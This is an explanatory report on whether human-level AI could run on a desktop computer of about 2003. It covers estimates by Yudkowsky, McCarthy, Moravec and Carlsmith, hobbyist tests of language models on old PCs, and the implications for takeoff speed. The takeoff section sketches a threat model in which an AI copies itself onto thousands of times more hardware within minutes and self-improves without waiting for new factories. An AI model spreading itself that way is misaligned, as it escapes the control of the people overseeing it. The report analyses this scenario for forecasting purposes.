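# Could human-level AI run on a desktop computer of the early 2000s, and what would that imply for the speed of AI takeoff?

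## The claim and the terms it depends on

Human-level AI is a computer system that can do the intellectual work of a capable human at human speed. Nobody knows how powerful a computer it would need. Many estimates are based on the human brain and imply a very large machine. A few researchers have guessed that an ordinary home computer from around 2000 would be enough, provided that somebody finds the right program. Their guess matters for forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because a program that runs on almost any computer could multiply and improve under quite different conditions from one that needs a data centre.

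One such guess comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. In late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson argued on their blogs about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The guess is on pages 256 and 257, in a comment on Hanson's post of 2 December 2008 about the future of manufacturing. The comment was an aside. Yudkowsky had just realised that he had never written a post against calculations of "human-equivalent computing power", and he began one there.

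Yudkowsky was disputing an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec projected how fast computers would be in 2008 and calculated that that year's supercomputers would match a human brain. Yudkowsky granted that Moravec had got the speed of the machines about right, and that AI theory was too poor to supply any evidence against the comparison with the brain. He still suspected that Moravec had overestimated the computing power needed. He thought a mind of "formidability roughly comparable to human" could run on a desktop computer of 2008, or maybe even on one from 1996. If a superintelligence (a mind far beyond any human's) designed it, a substantially smaller computer might be enough.

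Yudkowsky gave two reasons. He now thought that evolution had not been all that clever in designing the brain, and that because neurons fire only about 100 times a second, the brain's methods of computing must be very wasteful. He gave no calculation for either reason and said so: "Just a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it." Readers can examine how much waste these reasons would explain, but the year 1996 is harder to assess because the comment doesn't show why they lead to that year rather than to 1986 or 2006.

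Yudkowsky returned to the subject thirteen years later, in an online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo on 4 October 2021 (MIRI 2021, index to the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*). In the transcript, they discuss whether a few great powers could control advanced AI as they had controlled nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky says he would be more cheerful about that if AI were all hardware, with no software that could keep getting orders of magnitude more efficient. Ngo then asks how much improvement people could get out of existing hardware by working on algorithms alone.

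Yudkowsky first answered that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with less fine motor control. Ngo clarified that he was asking what humans could achieve in a reasonable amount of research time, "say, a decade of holding hardware fixed". Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised if the most human ingenuity could eventually achieve was AGI (artificial general intelligence, a near synonym of human-level AI) on a home computer from 1995. He could not say whether people would need a century or a millennium of work to come near that limit.

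Ngo asked about a decade, but Yudkowsky answered with a limit that people might approach over centuries. When the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quoted the exchange in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he left out Ngo's line about the decade. Readers of the shortened quotation could mistake the remark about 1995 for a forecast of what better algorithms will soon achieve, although Yudkowsky did not say what hardware would be enough in ten years. A moment later, he was willing to suppose that governments holding all the specialised chips could keep control for seven years while software cut the hardware requirement by a factor of 44. He worried instead about a change of method as large as the arrival of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that has dominated AI since the 2010s.

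Yudkowsky's guess hardly changed between the two occasions, from a desktop of 1996 to a home computer of 1995. His other views did change, and in September 2021 he told Ngo that deep learning and the game-playing program AlphaZero had shifted him a lot. The guess may have stayed stable because it rests on something deeper than the AI methods of the day, or only because no experiment has ever tested it. Byrnes looked for a written justification of the 286 and 1995 claims but knew of none.

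John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, made a similar claim about even older computers. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers, he gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years before were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He noted that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas.

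Counting back thirty years from 12 November 2007, the date on the text with that sentence, points to the machines of 1977. But McCarthy used the same words in the version of *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* dated 4 April 2000, which points to 1970, and a preprint archive has a still earlier record of the essay, from 1998. He evidently left the phrase unchanged over the years, so the machines shouldn't be dated more precisely than "the 1970s".

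McCarthy argued that when people beat computers at a task, or computers need a great deal of computation to match people, this proved that the programmers did not understand the mechanisms the task requires. For example, the chess programs of the time played at grandmaster level by examining enormous numbers of positions, and he expected that a better understanding of how humans play would yield equally good programs that did far less computation. This is a reason to expect large savings, but it does not show that they would be large enough to run human-level AI on a computer of the 1970s. McCarthy gave no figure for how much computation human-level intelligence would need.

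The sources therefore name machines from the 1970s, 1982, 1995, 1996 and 2008. None names a machine from the early 2000s, but that period falls within the range, towards the later end, where the claim is easier to satisfy. A desktop of 2003 would be much more than enough if a home computer of 1995 would do. If the minimum is a desktop of 2008, the 2003 machine would fall short by a factor of perhaps ten, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

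### Four separate questions

Whether human-level AI could run on a desktop computer of the early 2000s involves four questions: whether a suitable program could exist, whether people could find it, whether the same machine could train it, and whether it would run at human speed. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence programming the 286, so the question is whether a suitable program exists, and decades of human failure to write one are no evidence against him. A limit of the machine itself could be evidence, and Byrnes passes on one objection of this sort, that handling live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is already more than a 286 can manage. Rough arithmetic is consistent with this. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at thirty frames a second comes to about nine million pixels a second, while the 286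 chips of the 1980s ran at some 6 to 12 million clock ticks a second and needed more than one tick for most instructions. This objection doesn't apply to a system that works only through text, which could still do a great deal of intellectual work. Byrnes's own objection, which does apply to such a system, is that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. His hunch is that the world is too complicated for so little stored knowledge.

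A program can exist without anyone knowing how to write it. McCarthy conceded this with "if only we knew", and added that most AI researchers thought human-level intelligence would require new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive. Yudkowsky's hundred or thousand years is also an estimate of how hard the program would be to find, and is much less startling than his claim about the machine. Someone could accept both of Yudkowsky's remarks and still expect the first human-level AI to run on enormous computers, with a desktop version arriving long afterwards.

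Because of how people now build AI, training a system takes computation beyond what running it takes. Engineers set up a neural network rather than writing out the system's abilities line by line. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the long computation that repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the network does well on a mass of examples. Running the system, also called inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task, and it takes far less computation. A small computer may therefore run a model that it could never have trained, much as a pocket calculator can use a table of logarithms that took years to compile. Neither Yudkowsky nor McCarthy claimed in these remarks that the old machine could do its own training.

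The condition of human speed matters because without a time limit the claim would be almost entirely about storage. A programmer can make a computer simulate any other kind of machine, as McCarthy pointed out, so an old desktop with enough storage and time could run nearly anything. Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is how many of these a machine does each second. A typical desktop of about 2003 could do roughly 10^10, or ten billion, at its peak. If a program needed 10^13 FLOP/s to think at the pace of a person, the desktop would run it a thousand times too slowly, and an hour's thought would take about six weeks. Yudkowsky specified human speed for the 286, but not for the home computer of 1995 or in the comment of 2008.

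The same figure gives a rough estimate of the computation available for training. A 2003 desktop running at peak speed for twenty years (about 6 × 10^8 seconds), roughly the time a person takes to grow up, would complete about 6 × 10^18 operations. A program that learned on that machine over the same period would have to match the abilities of an educated adult within that many operations.

### How high the bar is

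People who argue about human-level AI often mean different levels of ability. McCarthy wanted programs that "solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans". In 2008 Yudkowsky used the word "formidability", which suggests a mind's power to get things done more than its test scores. Byrnes means AI as capable as John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, and able to invent new science and technology.

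Byrnes set a much higher bar than Metaculus, a forecasting website, but estimated that meeting it would take far less computation. When he wrote, the median estimate from 108 forecasters there was that human-parity AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. That is thirty million times the peak of the 2003 desktop. Byrnes thought the figure was too high by a factor of at least about 3,000, and gave 75% odds that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 would be enough to meet his own bar. His tentative explanation was that brute force, in the form of a very large language model, might pass the easier test, while a von Neumann would require new ideas that would also reduce the computation needed. His estimate is for running such a system after people have learned how to build it and spent a few years making it efficient.

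### Why takeoff depends on the answers

A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one years to decades. MIRI's index summarizes the two sides as of 2021. The AI researcher Paul Christiano held that the essential technology already existed and that its impact would grow gradually and predictably as people gave it more computing power. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, it would probably surprise the world and advance very quickly.

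If human-level AI can run at human speed on an old desktop, then the world's existing computers are a hardware overhang, a stock far larger than one copy of the program needs, and a great many copies could be running soon after the discovery. In a post dated the same day as Hanson's, Yudkowsky contrasted human ancestors, whose brains took around five million years to grow fivefold, with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. A low requirement would also mean that the first human-level program, if clumsy, has a lot of room to improve on the chips it already uses. It could then drive an intelligence explosion, in which each gain in ability makes the next come sooner, without waiting for new factories. The work of finding and training the program can slow takeoff. If the small program comes only after a century of research, people will have lived with larger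 and clumsier versions for most of that time, and takeoff may be over before any desktop is involved. And if each major improvement needs a fresh round of training in a data centre, the pace depends on who owns the data centres and how long the training takes, even if everyone else can run the result on a desktop.

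## What a desktop computer of about 2003 could do

All the calculations in this report use the same reference desktop, a typical home computer of about 2003. Its processor does about 10^10 FLOP/s at peak. It has 0.5 GB of memory, which the processor can read at about 5 GB/s, and an 80 GB disk.

### The parts of the machine

The processor is a Pentium 4, Intel's main desktop chip of the period. Its peak speed is its clock rate multiplied by the number of operations it can complete per tick. *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor*, by Intel engineers (Hinton, Sager, Upton et al., 2001), gives two additions and two multiplications per tick for 32-bit floating-point numbers. A 1.5 GHz chip therefore peaks at 6 billion operations a second, and a 3 GHz chip at 12 billion.

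Few people owned the 3 GHz chip in 2003. In April of that year, Intel (2003) announced a new version at $417 each in orders of a thousand. In June, *Intel Pentium 4 3.0GHz 800MHZ FSB Processor Review* (Sun, 2003) described it as one of the most expensive processors on the market. A more ordinary 2.5 GHz Pentium 4 comes to exactly 10^10 FLOP/s.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can fetch from memory each second. The Pentium 4's link to memory carried eight bytes at a time. The April 2003 version made 800 million transfers a second, which gives the maximum of 6.4 GB/s that the review site AnandTech reported. The fastest earlier version made 533 million, or 4.3 GB/s. The round figure of 5 GB/s lies between the two, and real programs get somewhat less than the maximum. The 0.5 GB of memory is also a round figure. Many home computers of 2003 came with half as much, and owners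 could pay to install two or four times as much.

Western Digital's 80 GB WD800JB is a good example of a disk from this period. Tom's Hardware's *Affordable and Reliable 80 and 160 GB Hard Drives* described it as one of the cheapest of its size. StorageReview measured read speeds of 49.3 MB/s at the outer edge of the disk and 29.2 MB/s near the centre. Reaching a random spot took 13.9 milliseconds on average, so the disk could look up about 70 scattered items a second. Even its fastest reads were a hundred times slower than reads from memory.

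The reference desktop leaves out the graphics card. The best gaming cards of 2003 could read their memory at around 20 GB/s, but they had only 128 or 256 MB and were hard to program for anything except graphics. A very determined programmer might have used one to make a program run a few times faster.

The next table compares the reference desktop with four other machines. The 286's clock rate and maximum memory come from *Intel Pentium processors*, a set of university lecture slides. The other figures for these four machines are approximate peaks for common parts.

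| Machine | Peak arithmetic (FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 286 at 12.5 MHz (design of 1982) | about 10^5, with a separate maths chip | usually about 1 MB, at most 16 MB | about 0.01 GB/s |
| Home PC of 1996 (Pentium, 200 MHz) | 2 × 10^8 | 16 to 32 MB | 0.5 GB/s |
| Reference desktop (2003) | 10^10 | 0.5 GB | 5 GB/s |
| Home PC of 2008 (two cores, 3 GHz) | 5 × 10^10 | 2 to 4 GB | 10 GB/s |
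| Gaming graphics card (Nvidia RTX 5090, 2025) | 10^14 | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s |

The reference desktop does about fifty times as much arithmetic as the 1996 PC that Yudkowsky named, and about a hundred thousand times as much as his 286. A human-level AI that could only just run on the 2003 desktop would therefore not confirm his guess about the 1996 PC, let alone his remark about the 286.

The graphics card does ten thousand times as much arithmetic per second as the reference desktop, but it has only 64 times as much memory and reads it only 360 times as fast. The best cards of January 2023 were almost as good, so Byrnes could be right that a gaming PC from then would be enough for human-level AI, even if the 2003 desktop is thousands of times too slow.

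### Two limits on the speed of a language model

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It is the kind of AI program whose computing needs are easiest to calculate. To produce each token, the computer multiplies nearly every parameter once by some number and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Looking back over the earlier text takes more computation, which matters mainly when the text is long.

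The processor must also fetch the parameters from memory. The Pentium 4 has a small, fast store on the chip, called a cache, but in the version that Hinton and colleagues described, it holds only 256 kilobytes, enough for about half a million parameters at 4 bits each. The processor has to read all of a larger model from memory for every token, so it can't write more tokens per second than the number of times it can read the whole model in a second.

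Developers usually train models with 16 or 32 bits for each parameter, but they can round the finished parameters to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with 500 million parameters takes up 0.25 GB. The reference desktop reads memory at 5 GB/s, so it can read the model at most 20 times a second, once for each token. Each token also takes 10^9 FLOP of arithmetic, so at 10^10 FLOP/s the desktop can compute at most 10 tokens a second. This lower limit is the model's maximum speed, and it equals about 450 English words a minute, compared with about 150 for human speech.

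On current hardware, memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model writes its answer, while arithmetic limits how fast it reads the user's text, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The computer has all the user's tokens when it starts reading, so it can fetch a parameter once and apply it to many of them. When it writes, it must finish one token before starting the next, so it has to fetch the parameters again for each token.

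Older processors do arithmetic so slowly that it can limit how fast a model both reads and writes text. In *Benchmarking llama.cpp on legacy hardware*, the hobbyist mgroeber ran a model with 7 billion parameters on a range of machines. A laptop from 2011 read and wrote at nearly the same speed, 1.98 and 1.90 tokens a second, while a laptop from 2025 read more than 30 tokens a second and wrote about 10.

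The reference desktop resembles the older laptop. It can do 2 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch one byte, while a model with 4-bit parameters needs 4 FLOP for every byte. The model would therefore read no faster than it writes, and would take more than eight minutes to read a document of 5,000 tokens, or around ten pages.

In practice, the speed would be well below 10 tokens a second. The Pentium 4 reaches its peak only when a program feeds it a steady, even mix of additions and multiplications. It also has no instructions for 4-bit numbers, so it must spend time unpacking each parameter before using it.

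### What people have run on old computers

Hobbyists have tried this on real machines, and their results show roughly how much speed is lost. EXO Labs, a company that makes software for running AI on people's own devices, bought a Pentium II computer with Windows 98 and 128 MB of memory for £118.88 on eBay. *Running Llama on Windows 98* explains how the company's engineers got a language model working on it, starting from llama2.c, a program of about 700 lines of C by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that runs models built like Meta's Llama 2. They compiled it with a 26-year-old compiler that runs on Windows 98 itself.

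A model with 260,000 parameters generated 39 tokens a second, and one with 15 million generated about one token a second. EXO Labs also estimated a speed of 0.0093 tokens a second for Llama 3.2 1B, which has a billion parameters. The computer never ran the full model, and the estimate is based on a piece of it that fitted into memory and on the speed of the disk. At that rate, a token would take nearly two minutes and a hundred-word reply about four hours.

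Andrew Rossignol used a newer machine, an Apple PowerBook G4 laptop from 2005. His model had 110 million parameters, according to AppleInsider's *A Powerbook G4 is barely fast enough to run a large language model*. *The PowerPC Has Still Got It* reports that it wrote 0.77 tokens a second and took four minutes to write a short paragraph. Rossignol then rewrote the central calculation to use the processor's vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once, but the speed rose only to 0.88 tokens a second. The small gain suggests that the processor spent most of its time waiting for memory.

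A Reddit user ran a model with 50 million parameters on a 1999 AMD Athlon processor, in a computer kept for playing old games. SupraLabs, which made the model, relayed the user's result of 1.3 tokens a second. The processor is too old for the software people normally use, so this user too used llama2.c, and had the AI model Claude write the missing code that converts text into tokens.

The test closest to the reference desktop is from 2026, when the YouTube channel Fully Buffered ran Llama 3.2 3B, with about 3 billion parameters, on a Pentium 4. Rocky (2026), in *An overseas YouTuber tested running a local LLM*, reports that the computer took 33 minutes to answer the question "What's a Pentium 4?" It wrote 0.21 tokens a second under Windows and 0.13 under Linux. Raising the clock rate from 3.2 to 4.3 GHz increased the speed to 0.33 tokens a second. The chip dates from 2006, and the computer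 had 8 GB of memory, sixteen times the reference desktop's 0.5 GB. The model would not fit into 0.5 GB even at 4 bits per parameter.

Multiplying each speed by 2 FLOP per parameter gives the useful arithmetic that each computer did:

| Computer | Parameters | Tokens per second | Useful arithmetic (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium II, Windows 98 | 15 million | 1.03 | 3 × 10^7 |
| Athlon, 1 GHz | 50 million | 1.3 | 1.3 × 10^8 |
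| PowerBook G4 | 110 million | 0.88 | 1.9 × 10^8 |
| Pentium 4, 3.2 GHz | 3 billion | 0.21 | 1.3 × 10^9 |

The Pentium 4 at 3.2 GHz has a theoretical peak of 1.28 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so it reached about a tenth of its peak. If the reference desktop also reached a tenth of its peak, it would run the 500-million-parameter model at about one token a second, or 45 words a minute, roughly the speed of an ordinary typist. Better software could probably improve on this, because Fully Buffered used a general-purpose program that nobody had tuned for a Pentium 4. A realistic range for the reference desktop is 1 to 10 tokens a second, though only the lower end is based on a test.

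Memory limits the size of the model. If the operating system takes 0.15 GB, the remaining 0.35 GB holds about 700 million parameters at 4 bits each. EXO Labs sees promise in a design called BitNet, in which each parameter can only be −1, 0 or 1 and needs about 1.58 bits. The same memory would hold about 1.8 billion of these. BitNet also replaces multiplication with addition and subtraction, and the Pentium 4 can add eight 8-bit whole numbers per tick, twice its rate for decimal numbers. In theory, a BitNet model that filled the memory could therefore also write about 10 tokens a second. Unpacking the parameters would again take time, and EXO Labs has not shown such a model running on an old computer.

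### What a model small enough to fit can do

Rossignol's model learned from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories in a small child's vocabulary, and it writes similar stories. The model on the Athlon is meant for general conversation and does it badly. SupraLabs called its output coherent, but the Reddit user found it "somewhat silly and inconsistent", and the published sample supports the user's description. The prompt was "Open the pod bay doors, HAL", a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The model replied with an order to open the gate doors, followed by fragments about network machines, somebody's son and closing a gap between lines.

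These two models are well below the size limit, and larger ones can be somewhat useful. Another hobbyist got several models running on a PowerBook G4 under Mac OS 9, including small ones from OpenAI and Alibaba. The resulting assistant writes short scripts that open programs and move files, and asks the user to confirm before it runs them. In August 2025, Google released Gemma 3 270M, which has 270 million parameters. Google recommended training the model further for one narrow job, such as sorting messages by topic or picking out names and dates, and said it was not meant for complex conversation. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up less than a third of the reference desktop's memory.

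So the reference desktop could produce fluent English and carry out some simple office tasks, but this is far below human-level AI. An engineer or a lawyer has a lot of reliable knowledge and can do work that takes many steps, noticing mistakes along the way. Models with a few hundred million parameters often get facts wrong and lose track of long tasks. Even fairly rare errors add up. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't correct itself will finish a fifty-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

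Speed is a smaller problem for short answers, since one token a second is about as fast as a person types. But many current models solve hard problems by writing long chains of reasoning before they answer. At one token a second, 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 28 hours.

The Reddit user remarked that people could have had this kind of AI in 1999 if they had had the right 200 MB file. The computer was already good enough to run the model, but people lacked the model itself, as well as the knowledge and the much larger computers needed to make one. McCarthy said something similar about the computers of the 1970s, but he was talking about human-level intelligence, whereas the model on the Athlon can barely hold a conversation. Small models have improved since the first ones appeared, so what current ones can do is not an upper limit on what 0.5 GB can hold.

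The reference desktop's disk could hold a much more capable model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out in August 2025 and which anyone can download. It is well behind the best models of late 2026. It has 117 billion parameters in a file of about 65 GB, but uses only about 5 billion of them for any one token. At peak speed, the Pentium 4 would take about one second per token to do the arithmetic. Because the model is too large for the desktop's memory, the computer would also have to read those 5 billion parameters from the disk, which would take about a minute per token. The small memory and slow disk would therefore limit this model much more than the processor would, and an answer of 1,000 tokens would take most of a day.

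## How much computation a human brain performs

The human brain is the only known system that can do everything people want from human-level AI. A computer that does as much computation as a brain should therefore be fast enough, given the right program. But published estimates of how much computation a brain does range from 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s. Most of the disagreement is about how much of the brain's biology a program would have to copy.

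### Moravec's retina argument

Moravec, whose estimate Yudkowsky disputed in 2008, was once a student of McCarthy. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s he came to doubt McCarthy's view that existing computers were fast enough. He was working on stereoscopic vision for computers, and his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time. He compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and concluded that the brain did about 10^12 operations a second, a million times as many as the machines he could use.

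In the 1980s he found a better starting point in the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres lead from it to the brain. Each one reports on a small patch of the image and signals where the light changes across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). The retina does this about ten times a second, and robot vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, calculated as follows:

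- A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million patches take 100 million instructions.
- Ten images a second take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP. Katja Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, converted Moravec's figure to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s using a formula based on the performance of real computers. By the same formula, the reference desktop runs at about 12,000 MIPS. It could do the work of a dozen human retinas, but it would need to be about 3,000 times faster in FLOP/s to match Moravec's estimate for the brain.

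Moravec's figure rose over the years, and so did the computer he thought people would need:

| Date | Operations per second | Basis | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Switching operations | In about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| 1988 | 10^13 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | In a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled up by volume | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

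Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed 10^13 operations a second, the figure in his 1988 book. A 2025 gaming graphics card does 10^14 FLOP/s. Moravec expected human-level AI to come later than the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines of this speed would start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

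According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), personal computers had just passed 100 MIPS in 1997, a millionth of the speed he estimated for a human brain. Yudkowsky thought home computers of the 1990s might be enough for human-level AI.

The first of two weak steps in the retina argument is the assumption that the retina only detects edges and movement. Neuroscientists now know that it also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adjusts to huge changes in brightness. A program that did all this would need more than 1,000 MIPS, though nobody knows how much more.

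The second is the scaling from retina to brain. Moravec scaled by volume because neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who studies the emulation of brains on computers, objected that the two tissues are built too differently to compare by volume and preferred to count neurons. The brain has between 1,000 and 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and perhaps a million times as many synapses, the connections between neurons. Depending on the measure used, the same estimate for the retina implies anywhere from 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second for the brain.

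*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) uses chess to check the estimate for a whole brain. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

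Moravec meant his figure of 100 million MIPS for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating the individual cells. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it is 1,000 instructions per second for each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

### Counting the signals between neurons

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a much more thorough attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods, relying most on the one that adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's signalling.

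When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre that branches and ends at synapses with other neurons. A spike that reaches a synapse makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, and a stronger synapse has a larger effect. Carlsmith's main calculation multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes that reach each one per second and by the FLOP needed to imitate the effect of each spike.

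**Synapses.** The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and Yudkowsky used a figure of about 100 in 2008. Carlsmith thinks the average is only 0.1 to 1, mainly because the brain's energy supply is limited. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fired 1.8 times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Multiplying Carlsmith's range by the number of synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second.

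**FLOP per signal.** In the simplest model, a program adds the strength of the synapse to a running total for the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. A real synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that modeling this takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP to cover this and other details.

The low end is therefore 10^13 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high end is 10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

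The program must also work out when each neuron fires. A very simple model that updates every 10 milliseconds needs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the electric currents through a cell's membrane, needs about a million. For 10^11 neurons, the total is again between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

The brain also learns, mainly by changing the strength of its synapses. Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per signal for this, but learning may take much less because many of the changes are slow. He adds nothing for other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that drift between cells, because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely aimed. Adding the three budgets would triple the total, a small difference in a range that spans a factor of 10,000.

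The range depends heavily on counting only the synapses that receive a spike. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, whether or not it has received a spike. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per update, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith sees these constant updates as an engineering problem, since a synapse that receives no spike has little to compute.

The count could also be far too high. Carlsmith tried a similar method on Nvidia's V100, a chip whose real speed is known. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip delivers only 10^14, because one useful operation takes many transistors. If counting synapses overestimated the brain's computation by the same factor, an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would shrink to 5 × 10^9, half the reference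 desktop's peak. There is no reason to expect the same factor, but the example shows that counting parts can greatly overestimate a machine's computation when we don't know how the machine works.

Some evidence from real brains also suggests a lower figure. The activity of a local network of thousands of neurons often follows only about ten independent patterns, so a program might be able to track those patterns instead of each neuron. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one.

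### Comparison, energy and communication

Carlsmith's second method generalises Moravec's by taking a program that does the job of one part of the brain and scaling up its computation to the whole brain. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, needs 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s, which equals the reference desktop's peak.

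To scale this up, Carlsmith guessed how much of the brain does the same job. In his middle case, the job takes 1% of the capacity of the visual cortex, the region that processes what the eyes see. That 1% is 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's capacity. He also assumed that truly human-level recognition would take 100 times the computation, because these networks fail on unusual images that people find easy. The result is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

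Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, so the share of it that sorts images may not be a meaningful quantity. Similar comparisons by the engineer Eric Drexler, using speech recognition and translation software, give estimates of 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Newer models of the retina lead to much higher estimates. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict when individual retinal cells will fire, and on Carlsmith's rough figures such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, compared with Moravec's figure of 10^9. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. But these networks probably use more computation than necessary. One of them needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels, twice what EfficientNet-B2 needs to recognise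 objects in much larger colour pictures. Predicting every spike may also be harder than performing the retina's function.

The third method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, any machine that erases a bit of information must give off a minimum amount of heat, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, so a computer running on the same power at body temperature could do at most about 10^21 of these FLOPs a second.

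A program could in theory need more computation than this estimate, because a machine can compute while erasing almost no bits, and a brain that did so could be doing more work than the calculation allows. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought the brain was very unlikely to work this way, because it is warm and noisy and uses far more energy than the physical minimum. A single spike in the cortex uses tens of billions of times the energy needed to erase a bit. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, which cells use for energy, to do the equivalent of one FLOP. That would put the limit below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

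The fourth method compares how fast information moves within brains and computers. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves no more information per second than a V100 does, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts treated each signal through a synapse as one step along a network of connections and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP per step, and at that ratio the brain would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate. The second also assumes that the brain has the same ratio of computation to communication as a supercomputer, which there is little reason to believe.

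In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) thinks it more likely than not that a computer doing 10^15 FLOP/s could match the brain's abilities if it had the right program. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required below 10%. These are one careful outsider's judgements, and Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

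### How much detail a simulation needs

Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked a different question in a 2008 report on whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software. They listed what a simulation would cost at different levels of biological detail:

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
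| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in the cells | 10^25 |
| States of groups of proteins | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The figures are rough. Carlsmith notes that the entry for spiking neurons does not fit the method used elsewhere in the table, which would give about 10^19 FLOP/s. The consensus in an informal poll at a workshop on the subject was that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and chemicals, which corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

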